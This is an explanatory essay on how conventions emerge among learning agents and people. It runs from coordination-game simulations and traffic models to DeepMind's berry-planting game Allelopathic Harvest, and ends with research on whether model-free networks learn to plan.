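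A second game of theirs leads learners upwards but stops them short of the top:

| | B's action 1 | B's action 2 | B's action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's action 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A's action 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A's action 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Random exploration makes action 3 look best to both agents, so they start with a reward of 5. Agent B then finds that action 2 gives a reward of 6 as long as A keeps to action 3. Once B has switched, A finds that action 2 gives a reward of 7, and both agents stay with action 2. They do not reach the best outcome, 11, because whichever agent moved towards it first would lose 30.

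Games in which the players' interests differ are harder still. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment in which two players moved around a grid. Independent Q-learning converged in only 20% of trials, while Nash-Q, which also learns from the other player's actions and rewards, converged in all of them. On a grid with three equilibria instead of one, even Nash-Q converged in only 68% to 90% of trials.

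### From two drivers to a hundred

A convention usually covers many people who seldom meet the same person twice. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, simulated this with 100 agents choosing between two options. In each round, a random pair met, and both agents got 1 if they chose the same option and $-1$ if they didn't. Each agent totaled the payoffs it remembered from each option and switched if the other option had the higher total.

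Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, given enough meetings, a population following this rule will reach a convention with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, and will then never leave it. Once everyone uses the same option, every meeting succeeds, so nobody's totals give them a reason to change. The proof requires that agents never choose at random after that point. The rule even leads everyone to cooperate in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium because each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. But cooperation took so long to emerge that they considered the rule useless for most practical purposes in that game.

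In the coordination game, conventions formed quickly. After 800 meetings, or about 16 per agent, more than 85% of the agents had chosen the same option in 3,010 of 4,000 runs. This rose to 3,298 runs when agents cleared their memory each time they switched options, because old results reflected a time when the others behaved differently. Adding options slowed agreement only moderately, and the number of options had to more than quadruple to halve the number of successful runs.

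Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, under any rule based on an agent's own experience, the number of meetings needed to settle on a convention must grow at least in proportion to $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of agents. At that rate, 1,000 agents need about 15 times as many meetings as 100. This is because an agent that starts with the losing option cannot change until it has met somebody, and chance leaves a few agents waiting a long time. With a memory of suitable length, Shoham and Tennenholtz's simple rule came close to this limit, so no other rule of this kind can be much faster in large groups.

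Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that when this game has two options, an agent that adds up its rewards makes the same choices as one that watches other people and copies the majority. Suppose a driver has kept left six times, meeting four people on the left and two on the right, so her total reward for left is $4 - 2 = 2$. She has kept right five times, meeting four people on the left and one on the right, so her total reward for right is $1 - 4 = -3$. She prefers left, which is also the side that most people she met were on, since eight kept left and three kept right. An observer who saw only the agents' choices could not tell whether they had any idea of what others were likely to do.

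Zschache (2017) tested a learning rule with better support from psychology, called melioration, in which people gradually shift towards whichever option has given them better rewards on average. His simulated actors also established conventions, but their success depended on who interacted with whom as well as on the payoffs.

### Forty drivers with habits

None of these agents has a habit of the repetition kind. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson and his co-author Thorbjørn Knudsen added one to a simulated road. In *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2003) put 40 drivers on a ring of 100 zones with two lanes, half going clockwise and half anticlockwise. Before each move, a driver looks up to ten zones ahead and calculates

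$$E = w_S\,s\,(2S_L - 1) + w_O\,o\,(2O_L - 1) + w_A\,a\,(C_R - C_L) + w_H\,g\,h$$

A driver moves to the left lane if $E$ is positive and to the right lane otherwise. $S_L$ is the share of cars ahead going her way that are keeping left, and $O_L$ is the share of oncoming cars that are keeping to their own left. $C_R$ is 1 if there is a car immediately ahead of her on the right and 0 if not, and $C_L$ is the same for the left. The last term contains her habit, $h$, which runs from $-1$ for the right to 1 for the left. The weights $w$ are the same for all drivers, while $s$, $o$, $a$ and $g$ are fixed personal dispositions that vary around 1. In many runs, drivers moved to the wrong side by mistake up to 2% of the time.

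A driver's habit $h$ builds up through repetition. After her $n$th move, it goes up by $1/(10+n)$ if she was on the left and down by the same amount if she was on the right. A newcomer who keeps left for ten moves has a habit of 0.67. Suppose her dispositions are all 1, the road immediately ahead is clear, and 40% of the cars in view in each direction are keeping left. With the weights that worked best without habit, 1.4 for $w_S$ and 0.9 for $w_O$, the traffic contributes $-0.28 - 0.18 = -0.46$, which pulls her to the right. If the habit weight is 1, her total is $0.67 - 0.46 = +0.21$ and she stays on the left.

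Habit greatly increased convergence, which Hodgson and Knudsen measured as the average share of cars on the more popular side. A value of 0.5 means no convention and 1 means a perfect one. When drivers made no mistakes, convergence averaged 0.64 without habit and 0.98 with a habit weight of 1. When they made mistakes on 2% of moves, the averages were 0.58 without habit and 0.90 with it. Across 30 random settings of the other weights, the habit weight explained 62% of the variation in convergence. In most settings, a variant in which drivers were inclined to repeat their last three positions helped less than habit did.

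The benefit depended on how far the drivers could see, as longer runs showed:

| Zones ahead in view | Convergence without habit | Convergence with a habit weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In Hodgson and Knudsen's traffic simulations, drivers who could see 30 zones ahead didn't need habits because they could follow the traffic. Drivers with a short view saw a small, misleading sample of the traffic, and habit kept them from changing sides in response to every cluster of cars. With no view ahead, habit helped very little, and crashes rose sharply. Habit alone never produced a convention in any of the simulations.

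In the two-driver game, if both drivers only repeat what they have done before, each strengthens her habit of driving on whichever side she happened to take first. Half of all pairs will match by luck, and the other half will keep colliding as their habits get stronger. For 40 drivers, the chance that all of them start on the same side is about 1 in 550 billion. Something other than repetition therefore has to create the convention that repetition then preserves.

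In this simulation, the convention came from watching other cars and from crashes. When two cars collided, the simulation replaced both drivers with newcomers who had no habits and new random dispositions. A stubborn driver on the less popular side was therefore likely to be replaced by someone free to follow the traffic. In one run without mistakes, 18 drivers kept to the opposite side from the rest and dodged oncoming cars so skilfully that nobody crashed. As a result, no drivers were replaced and the road stayed divided.

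No driver on the ring learned from reward, so the simulation provides little evidence about cached values. It is closer to the account of Miller and colleagues, in which some other process chooses the action and repetition makes it last. The simulation also shows that this process can be copying the cars ahead, which requires no planning.

### Learning to take turns

In the games so far, a convention is a single action that everyone repeats. Conventions such as taking turns require people to change their behaviour in a coordinated way, which is much harder for simple learners.

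Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, studied how people settle on a convention using a game called the Battle of the Exes. Two former partners take their coffee break at the same time, and the town has one good coffee shop and one mediocre one. If they go to the same shop, neither enjoys the break and both get nothing. If they go to different shops, the one at the better shop gets more. The 284 pairs in the experiment were paid 1 cent for the worse option and either 2 or 4 cents for the better one. A pair could share the better shop fairly by alternating, or by each sticking to one location, since the better payoff moved between two locations at random.

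Some pairs chose in secret at the start of each round and could not change course. Others steered their figures across the screen and could react to each other on the way. On average, pairs earned about 70% of the available money with secret choices and 84% with real-time play, whatever the stakes. But in real-time play, pairs settled into more stable patterns when the better shop paid 4 cents than when it paid 2. Hawkins and Goldstone compare the low-stakes game to walking through a crowded market, where people can avoid each other as they go and don't need a rule.

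In *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) had pairs of simulated robots play the same game using temporal-difference learning, a model-free method based on reward prediction errors. Each robot learned whether to head for the better shop, head for the worse one or commit to neither, based only on whether it had received the better payoff, the worse payoff or nothing in the last round.

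When the robots could not react during a round, they reached an efficiency of 0.45 with low stakes and 0.46 with high stakes. Efficiency here is the share of rounds in which the pair went to different shops, because every such round pays out the full amount. Two people tossing coins would score 0.50. In the low-stakes game, the equilibrium for random choice is for each player to go to the better shop two times in three, which would score $2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.44$. Over the same 50 or 60 rounds that people had, the robots therefore learned to coordinate only about as well as they would have by chance.

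In the real-time version, Freire and colleagues added reflexes that drew each robot towards the rewards and steered it away from the other robot. Efficiency rose to 0.86 and 0.88, level with people. Neither the reflexes nor the learning did as well alone. But the robots were still much less predictable than people. Surprisal, which measures how unexpected each outcome is given the earlier ones, averaged 1.17 and 1.09 for the robots and 0.61 and 0.56 for people. Some pairs of robots settled into taking turns, or into letting one always have the better shop, mostly when the stakes were high. But in general, the reflexes helped the robots earn as much as people by resolving clashes one at a time, like the pedestrians in the market, without giving the robots a convention.

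Freire and colleagues attribute the difference to how the robots learn. A person can think of "taking turns" as one idea. The robot has to learn two separate rules, to go to the worse shop after getting the better payoff and to the better shop after getting the worse one, and its partner has to learn both at the same time. People also arrive with years of practice at taking turns, so 50 rounds is a demanding test for a robot with no experience. Other model-free learners have done better on the two-player game. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues cite earlier work in which independent Q-learners settled into stable strategies when the experimenters chose suitable learning rates and exploration levels.

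Turn-taking seems to get harder as groups grow. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had between two and ten independent Q-learners compete repeatedly for a prize that a learner could win in full only if no other learner claimed it. The learners often shared the rewards almost equally, with fairness scores above 0.9. But a group can score well on fairness even if each member wins several times in a row and then loses several times in a row. On measures that account for the order of wins, the learners did worse than agents choosing at random, by between 34% and 74% on one of them. The learners were deliberately simple, so better ones might do well.

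People can also discover turn-taking by accident. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had pairs choose between a freeway and a side road for 300 rounds. Both got 0 if they shared the freeway. If only one took it, that person got 300 and the other lost 100, so alternating brought each an average of 100. The instructions hinted that varying one's choices would help, but most people didn't see the solution at first. Eventually, 17 of the 24 pairs settled into alternating.

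If one of the two people changes roads in a fraction $r_1$ of rounds and the other in a fraction $r_2$, they take on average $2/(r_1 r_2)$ rounds to first swap roads by chance. This is 200 rounds if each changes one time in ten, and 50 if each changes one time in five. The formula fitted the experiments well, and people who rarely changed roads often never found the pattern. By the same reasoning, four people who each change one time in ten would take about 27,000 rounds.

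Helbing and colleagues reproduced their main results with a trial-and-error learning model. But when two pairs who had already learned to alternate played together as a group of four, they coordinated quickly every time, whereas groups that included inexperienced players struggled. The experienced players knew what kind of solution to look for, knowledge that a table of values for the two-person game would not have given them.

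## What did DeepMind's berry-planting simulation show?

People who have learned to take turns in one game can look for a similar solution in another, but a learner that starts with no knowledge has to find a convention by chance. Köster and colleagues tested whether model-free learners could do this in a world too large to explore fully. They put 24 simulated agents in a field of berry plants, where everyone can eat more if one colour takes over, but different agents get more reward from different colours.

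### Why propose a third explanation?

According to Köster and colleagues, most theories treat conventions as the result of either calculation or evolution. Governments calculated when they agreed to adopt the euro, since each knew what the others stood to gain. In evolutionary theories, practices that work survive and spread through inherited instincts or imitation. The folk history of money, in which coins slowly displaced barter, is one example.

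Köster and colleagues doubt that calculation can explain how people discover a new convention. In Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, a person assigns a probability to every possibility and updates it as evidence comes in. A possibility she has never thought of has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished small worlds, where people can always consider the possibilities before they act, from large worlds, where they must sometimes deal with a problem only when it arises. Bayesian theory works only in small worlds, and a group that needs a new convention is often in a large one.

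This objection is strong against an ideal reasoner who must list every possibility in advance. It is weaker against ordinary planning, because people can plan with a rough model of a few options and add others as they find them.

Evolution doesn't need such a list, because it works backwards from results. Model-free learning does too, but it changes the learner's own behaviour through practice. Köster and colleagues give the example of a jazz band that rehearses with a new member until everyone fits together, and has to rehearse again when circumstances change. They don't know what share of real conventions forms this way, though they see no reason to think it is small. They also accept that some conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, may start with planning and become habits later.

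Their model rests on five premises:

1. The world is large and the agents don't know its rules.
2. There is more than one Nash equilibrium.
3. Agents have different tastes.
4. Trying to coordinate takes time that an agent could spend earning rewards.
5. Each agent learns by storing long-run values from its past experience and acts on them.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents meet the second premise but not the first, because they chose between two options and so had almost nothing to explore. Premises 1 to 4 make a convention hard to reach, and the fifth restricts agents to habit-like learning.

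### The field and its rules

The game's name, Allelopathic Harvest, refers to allelopathy, the way some plants suppress their neighbours with chemicals. The field is a grid of about 1,500 squares with 685 berry plants, 137 in each of five colours. Each round, or episode, lasts 8,000 steps. At each step, an agent can move, turn, fire a planting beam in one of the five colours, or fire a zapping beam that removes another agent from the field for 200 steps.

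All berries start unripe. An agent earns a reward only by walking over a ripe berry and eating it, after which the plant has to ripen again. The planting beam changes the colour of an unripe plant, but using it brings no immediate reward. The agent then turns the colour it planted, so nearby agents can see which colour it planted last.

At every step, each unripe berry has a chance of ripening that depends on how many plants in the field share its colour. The chance rises gently at first and then steeply. The formula in the paper's appendix can't be right as printed, because it gives a probability above 1 for any colour with more than 48 plants. But its main term grows with the cube of the number of plants, so a cube roughly approximates the curve. On that assumption, a berry in an evenly mixed field ripens at $0.2^3 = 0.008$ of the rate in a field of one colour, and a berry whose colour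 covers half the field ripens at 0.125 of the one-colour rate.

Each agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for eating any other berry. In the standard version, four of the five colours are each the favourite of six agents, and the fifth is nobody's favourite.

Köster and colleagues use these tastes to separate what Bicchieri calls unconditional and conditional preferences. An unconditional preference guides what someone does when she doesn't need to take others into account. A conditional preference depends on what she expects others to do. An agent with a taste for red would plant red if it were alone, but it may do better planting yellow if most others already do. Köster and colleagues say a convention exists when agents plant a different colour from the one their tastes alone would predict.

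A model-free learner only partly fits Bicchieri's idea because it stores no expectations about other agents. An agent that plants yellow among yellow-planters behaves as if it had a conditional preference, but it has only learned that planting yellow brings reward.

Each agent has its own neural network, which starts with random settings and learns only from that agent's experience. The network receives an image of the 11 by 11 squares around the agent, about 8% of the field. It produces a probability for each of the 12 possible actions and an estimate of the value of the agent's situation. Training makes an action more likely if the rewards that follow are better than the estimate and less likely if they are worse. With 24 agents, about $8 \times 10^{25}$ combinations of actions are possible at every step, so the agents can try only a tiny fraction of them.

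### How much of a convention is there?

Köster and colleagues treat convention as a matter of degree. They compare the mix of colours that a population produces with the mix they would expect if every agent single-mindedly planted its favourite colour. If $N_k$ of the $N$ agents favour colour $k$, and there are $K$ colours, the expected mix is

$$\Sigma_{TS} = \frac{1}{N}\left(N_1, N_2, \dots, N_K\right)$$

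The degree of conventionality is then the distance between this mix and the actual average mix $\Sigma$:

$$C = \mathcal{M}(\Sigma_{TS}, \Sigma)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ can be any measure of the distance between two distributions. One simple choice is to add up the differences between the shares of each colour and halve the total. With four groups of six agents, tastes predict 25% for each of four colours and none of the fifth, which gives these scores:

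| Field | Distance from the mix that tastes predict |
|---|---|
| 25% of each favoured colour | 0 |
| 20% of each colour, as at the start | 0.20 |
| 58% red and the rest evenly split | 0.44 |
| All red | 0.75 |

The starting field scores 0.20 even if no agent plants anything, so a low score doesn't always mean that agents have begun to coordinate. The prediction also assumes that every agent could spread its colour equally well if it tried.

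The colour mix is a sensible measure because it results from what the agents do, and an agent that only eats has no effect on it. Researchers studying other settings would need a measure with similar properties. Köster and colleagues report most of their results as colour shares rather than as a single score.

### Why a field of one colour is stable

Köster and colleagues prove that a field of one colour, which they call a monoculture, is a Nash equilibrium under certain assumptions. Suppose the whole field is yellow, and one agent with a taste for red turns a share $\delta$ of it red. If $F(x)$ is the ripening chance of a colour that covers a share $x$ of the field, the yellow berries' chance falls from $F(1)$ to $F(1-\delta)$, and the agent gains red berries with a chance of only $F(\delta)$. If it values a red berry $t$ times as much as a yellow one, the change doesn't pay as long as

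$$t < \frac{F(1) - F(1-\delta)}{F(\delta)}$$

With a cubic curve and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $(1 - 0.729)/0.001 = 271$. A red berry would have to be worth more than 271 yellow ones, but in the simulation it is worth 2.

The proof assumes that the agent eats the same share of each colour. If the agent instead ate every red berry and bore only one twenty-fourth of the loss of yellow berries, with the others bearing the rest, the limit would fall to about 11, still well above 2. The steep curve therefore preserves the monoculture even when an agent can keep all the berries from its own patch.

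When agents' tastes differ, monocultures are also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make some agents better off without making others worse off. With five colours, there are five possible monocultures, and a group that prefers one colour will do less well in the other four.

The simulations matched the proof. When the researchers started four groups of six agents in an all-yellow field, the agents learned not to plant or zap, and they ate as many berries as the game allowed. In another test, which the paper mentions without showing the data, all 24 agents favoured red but started in a yellow field, and they didn't turn it red. A red field would have doubled their reward per berry, but no agent could gain by starting the change alone.

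### Free riders and false starts

Reaching a monoculture from a mixed field is much harder. Köster and colleagues separated the obstacles by comparing four settings:

| Field at the start | Tastes | Obstacle | Berries eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | All 24 agents favour it | None | Most |
| One colour | Four groups of six | None, though some agents earn more than others | Most |
| Five colours, evenly mixed | All 24 agents favour the same one | Free riding | Fewer |
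| Five colours, evenly mixed | Four groups of six | Free riding and starting up | Fewest |

Even when all 24 agents in a mixed field favoured the same colour, they stopped planting once it covered about 58% of the field, or about 397 of the 685 plants. Converting the other 288 would have taken 12 successful plantings per agent, in an episode of 8,000 steps. If ripening speed rises with the cube of the colour's share of the field, converting them would have made each berry ripen five times as fast.

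The agents stopped at a 58% monoculture because of the free-rider problem. An agent that plants gives up time it could spend eating, while everyone shares the extra berries. All 24 would gain from a fuller monoculture, but each gains more if the others do the planting. At 58%, berries are plentiful enough that an agent earns more by eating than by planting.

The agents' discounting of future rewards may also contribute. Köster and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. A converted plant speeds up ripening for the rest of the episode, which may last thousands of steps, but most of that benefit comes too late to have much effect on the agents' learning. A higher discount factor might therefore lead to more planting.

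The start-up problem appears when agents prefer different colours. Each group replants what the others have planted, so no colour gets far enough ahead to ripen quickly. Sociologists describe the obstacle as people's fear that their efforts will be in vain. The simulated agents learn not to plant without any such expectation, because planting brings them little reward while other agents keep undoing it.

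To test this explanation, the researchers varied how many agents favoured yellow and divided the rest evenly among red, green and blue. Agents planted very little when the yellow group was small. Once the group passed a certain size, planting jumped to the level at which free riding becomes the main obstacle. The population ate well in only seven runs, all with a large yellow share in the field. Some populations with a large yellow group still failed, so a large group seems necessary but not sufficient.

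Köster and colleagues count at least eleven stable states in the five-colour game. Five are full monocultures, which the agents could not reach from most starting points. Another five are partial monocultures at about 58%, and the last is a conflict in which no colour is widespread. They regard all eleven as conventions, but calling the conflict a convention stretches the word, because no group has given up its own colour to fit in with the others.

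### How minorities came to plant red

The clearest sign of a convention came from longer runs with unequal groups. Eleven agents favoured red, and the other three groups had five, four and four members. At first, each group planted its own colour. Red spread over time, with green and yellow as secondary colours, until support for yellow collapsed. The blue group learned to plant red, and the yellow group later did too. The agents planted less and less, probably because they undid each other's work less often. Runs from other random starting points gave similar results.

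Because 11 of the 24 agents preferred red berries, tastes alone would predict a field that was 46% red. Red planting by agents who preferred other colours is therefore stronger evidence of a convention than a large share of red, since those agents still earned only 1 from a red berry and 2 from one of their own colour.

An agent that prefers blue berries can still gain more by planting red. Suppose red covers 45% of the field and blue covers 15%. If the ripening rate rises with the cube of a color's share of the field, each red berry ripens 27 times as fast as each blue one, and an extra red plant adds about 27 times as many red berries as an extra blue plant adds blue ones. Even if the agent gets half as much reward from a red berry, it would gain over 13 times as much by planting red, provided it ate the same share of both colors. The agent doesn't need to know any of this. It only has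 to plant red occasionally and get more reward afterwards, though the delay and the actions of 23 other agents make it hard to learn which action brought the reward.

The researchers reset the field to an even mix at the start of every episode, so the agents had to replant it each time. The convention is stored in their learned policies. In Hodgson and Knudsen's traffic simulation, a newcomer could follow the cars ahead, but agents starting an episode in the berry field have nothing to follow. The policies were also slow to change, since the agents didn't adapt when the researchers varied the mix of tastes from one episode to the next.

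These results support the claim that model-free learners can form a convention, even one that goes against some of their tastes. But Köster and colleagues chose a ripening curve that would let agents discover the benefits of planting and draw them towards one colour. The simulation doesn't show how often people face such strong and steadily growing rewards for coordinating. It also had no human players, so we don't know whether people would arrive at one colour in the same way or simply talk it over and agree on one.

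### What decides which colour wins?

A small group can get its way if its preference is strong enough. With 16 agents in one group and 8 in the other, the researchers raised the reward that the smaller group got from its favourite berry. At very high rewards, the smaller group shifted the field towards its own colour.

Köster and colleagues also expected a group to do better if a few members had especially strong preferences, because those members might start planting first and draw in the others. They tested this with three groups of eight agents. In two groups, every agent got a reward of 3 for its favourite berry. In the third, the reward varied between 2 and 5, with the same average. Contrary to the prediction, the uniform groups generally did better. The researchers suggest that a group has to act alike to reach critical mass, the level of support at which joining in becomes worthwhile.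 The comparison is based on six runs.

The researchers also ran the simulation with four equal groups and one colour of berry much brighter than the rest, and the bright colour came to dominate. They compare this to Schelling's focal points, solutions that stand out to everyone, such as meeting at Grand Central Station. But Schelling's volunteers could reason that others would also think of the station, whereas the berry agents favoured the bright colour because brighter objects produce a stronger signal in their networks. All the agents had the same kind of network, so they shared this bias. A shared perceptual bias can therefore partly replace the shared expectations that Lewis and Schelling described, provided that it leads everyone to the same choice.

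Theorists disagree about whether the ability to punish helps groups to act together. In this game it hindered coordination. When the researchers disabled the zapping beam, the field became less mixed. A zapped agent can't eat or plant for 200 steps, or 2.5% of the episode. An agent can also gain by zapping a rival for nearby berries, whatever colour that rival has been planting, so zapping needn't discourage planting the wrong colour. When the researchers added walls that divided the field into four connected areas, agents zapped each other more.

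Agents also formed a stronger convention in runs where every berry was worth the same, so they had no conflicting preferences. One colour became more dominant, and rewards rose. This version is closer to the two-driver game.

### Later versions of the game

Allelopathic Harvest later became part of Melting Pot, a set of games for testing how groups of learning agents deal with strangers. In one test from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), four agents that favour red join twelve that persistently plant green. The newcomers should switch to green, because continuing to plant red makes everyone worse off. In another, a single visitor keeps planting green among agents that favour red, and they should zap it before it plants too much.

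*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a smaller version with 16 agents, 348 plants, three colours and episodes of 2,000 steps. A berry's chance of ripening is $5 \times 10^{-6}$ times the number of plants of the same colour, so it rises linearly instead of along a steep curve. If agents ate every berry as soon as it ripened, a single-colour field would produce about 0.6 berries per step and an evenly mixed field about 0.2. Agents still gain from coordinating, but much less than in the original.

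The 2020 proof doesn't cover this linear version, because the limit on $t$ in the formula falls from 271 to 1, below the favourite berry's value of 2. The formula leaves out the extra plants that a more common colour has to ripen. If we count them, total production grows with the square of the colour's share, and the limit rises to $(1 - 0.81)/0.01 = 19$. But if the deviating agent ate all its own berries and bore only a sixteenth of the loss, the limit would be about 1.2. An agent that could guard its own patch might therefore gain by breaking the convention, depending on how much time it spent planting and guarding.

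Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, used a linear curve and added a way for agents to learn what their group punishes. They wrote that learners who share no information usually fail to coordinate on a good solution when several exist, unless the environment has special features, and cited the 2020 study among their examples. Half of their 16 agents favoured red, half favoured green, and none favoured blue.

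In this version, every agent could learn from every zap in the field, including those it didn't see. Each agent trained a second network to predict whether the group would zap an agent in a given situation. It received a small bonus of 0.2 for zapping when its network predicted that the group would, and a penalty of 0.4 for zapping when it didn't. Agents that had recently eaten without planting tended to turn grey, so others could recognise free riders.

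Over 20 runs, the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more than those without the extra network. The total number of zaps hardly changed, so the gain must have come from which agents got zapped, or when. In the 2020 game, removing the zapping beam had helped the convention. These results are compatible if zapping helps only when agents consistently aim it at the same behaviour, although the games also differed in other ways.

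Some of these groups settled on blue, the colour nobody favoured. If agents happened to plant blue early and zapped free riders, their networks learned to treat planting blue as acceptable, and the pattern stabilised. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to the arbitrariness of real social norms. By the distinction in the first section, this pattern is partly a norm, because punishment helps maintain it. An agent that switched away from the common colour could lose berries and also get zapped.

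Trivedi et al., in *Altared Environments*, made the group's rules visible by adding an "altar", an object in the game that encodes which actions the group punishes. Agents with the altar cooperated better in Allelopathic Harvest than agents whose rules were hidden, and both did better than agents with no rules.

Allelopathic Harvest was also one of four games in a 2023 contest to build agents that could cooperate with strangers. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 8 of the 23 teams in the final phase beat the best existing agents across the four games combined. Some of the successful teams used hand-written rules, so we can't judge from their scores how well agents can do by learning alone.

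## Were the simulated agents really acting without planning?

Köster and colleagues trained their berry agents with a model-free method and suggested that habit-like cognition may support some human conventions. These claims are separate because the training method determines how experience changes a network, while planning and habit are ways the trained network might choose actions. A chess pupil who is told only whether she won or lost each game could still teach herself to look several moves ahead, because doing so helps her win. A network that learns only from reward might also learn to plan.

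### Inside a berry agent

Several layers of a berry agent's network condense the image it receives and pass the result to a recurrent network with 128 memory units. The recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at the next step, so the agent's choices can depend on what it saw earlier in the episode.

The agents' training method is called actor-critic, after the policy (the actor) and the estimated value (the critic). It changes the network by

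$$\Delta\theta \propto \left[G - V(h)\right]\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid h)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, and $h$ for what the agent has seen so far. $V(h)$ is the network's estimate of the value of $h$, and $G$ is the discounted reward that followed action $a$, plus an estimate of later rewards. The last term is the change in the weights that makes $a$ more likely. The formula contains no prediction of where an action leads, so the method is model-free.

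The agents were also trained with contrastive predictive coding, which does not depend on reward. This technique generally trains a network to tell what really comes next from false alternatives. Here, it adjusted the network so that its memory differed between moments close together in time. The berry agents may therefore have learned something about how their world changes, although the researchers gave them no procedure for searching ahead.

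A recurrent agent can adapt through its weights, which training changes slowly over many episodes, and through its memory, which changes at every step. If training has taught the network to use its memory well, the agent can adjust to new circumstances within an episode even if its weights stay fixed.

### Twelve networks in 24 places

Köster and colleagues tested whether their agents could adjust in this way. They trained 12 networks instead of 24. Five got more reward for red berries, three for blue, two for green and two for yellow. In each episode, they filled each of the 24 places with a network drawn at random, and the same network could fill several places. Red might have 16 supporters in one episode and seven in another. The agents could have learned to find out which colour had the most support in each episode and settle on it.

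The agents did not learn to do this. The researchers describe such rapid adaptation as a common test of model-based behaviour, so the failure is some evidence that the agents were inflexible. But they had little reason to adapt. With random draws, blue has more supporters than red in only about one episode in eight, and red has at least as many as any other colour in about four episodes in five. Even when blue is ahead, planting it gains little. If nine places favour blue and eight favour red, a berry is worth 1.375 on average in an all-blue field and 1.333 in an all-red one, a gain of 3%. Always planting red would have been nearly as good as adapting.

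The test also measured the behaviour of a whole group. An agent that worked out that blue had the most support would gain little by planting blue while the others planted red. The support for blue would also have been hard to work out, because each agent saw only the squares around it and could judge the others' tastes only from what they planted and ate. A group of planners might have failed too, and the researchers had no such group for comparison.

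### The missing devaluation test

Köster and colleagues did not run an outcome devaluation test, which would have involved changing how much a colour was worth to a trained agent and checking whether it stopped planting. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the agents' planting was habitual in the technical sense.

The test would not show whether the agents were acting from habit if researchers stopped updating their weights when making red berries worth −1. Agents that had settled on red would keep planting it indefinitely, because reward affects them only through those updates. Like a rat that had never tasted the bad pellets, they would have had no chance to learn that the outcome had become bad.

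A test closer to the rat experiments would let an agent eat bad red berries in a field where it could not plant, while its weights were still changing. The researchers would then return it to a field of unripe berries and count how often it planted red. If the agent's planting depended on what red berries were now worth, it should immediately plant red less often. But the same network layers contribute to both eating and planting, so learning to avoid red berries might also disturb planting by accident. The researchers would need to check that the agent still planted other colours as before.

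*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI agents that learn from the consequences of their actions. Experimenters would either set an outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome was now worthless. The paper warns that behaviour alone reveals little about how an agent chooses, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways. Its proposed experiment therefore also uses interventions.

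### A network that learns to learn

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) showed how far a network's behaviour can depart from its training method. They used a model-free actor-critic method to train a recurrent network of 48 units on a version of the two-step task. At each step, the network received the current screen and its last action and reward. The chances of reward varied, so the network had to keep working out which screen was more likely to give a reward. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new episodes, where it could learn only through changes in its activity.

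The network behaved like a planner. Across eight separate training runs, it tended to switch its first choice after a win that followed a rare transition. In one trained network, a model-based algorithm explained 89% of the variation in reward prediction errors, while a model-free algorithm explained almost none. In another task, the trained network adjusted its choices as if its learning rate were at least a hundred times higher than the one used to train its weights.

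Wang and colleagues suggest that the brain may work similarly, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex by a model-free method until the cortex can learn quickly by itself. If so, model-free learning could help create a convention that people then follow by reasoning.

In an earlier version of this work, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), the network did no better than chance when the researchers left the last reward out of its input. Köster and colleagues describe the berry agents as receiving only an image. The missing reward input may have made learning within an episode harder, but not necessarily impossible. Wang and colleagues note that any signal closely tied to reward could serve in place of the reward itself, and a berry agent could see which berries it had eaten.

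The planner's pattern may also have another explanation. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained similar networks on the task and fitted several kinds of learner to their choices. Two kinds fitted best, planners and learners that track a hidden state, but only the hidden-state learners matched the networks' choices from trial to trial. With more training, the networks moved closer to this strategy. Like the hidden-state program that Akam and colleagues simulated, such a network can switch after a few results without working out where its choices lead, so an agent can be flexible without planning.

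Another example is the agent that Moskovitz and colleagues built. According to *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, its complex policy shows the planner's pattern on the two-step task and its default policy shows the model-free pattern, so a single trained network can contain both. More recently, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, used the meta-learning approach to build a recurrent network that learns which calculations to carry out before choosing. In simple choices, it allocated its computation almost optimally.

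### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

In the two-step task, a hidden-state rule can replace looking ahead. Doing without lookahead is much harder in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a walled grid onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained several networks on Sokoban with the same type of actor-critic method that Köster and colleagues later used. Their best network had three recurrent layers, each with a memory laid out like the puzzle's grid, and ran them three times before every move. It solved 99% of new puzzles. A network built to simulate future moves solved 84%, and one with an ordinary recurrent memory, without the grid layout, solved 74%.

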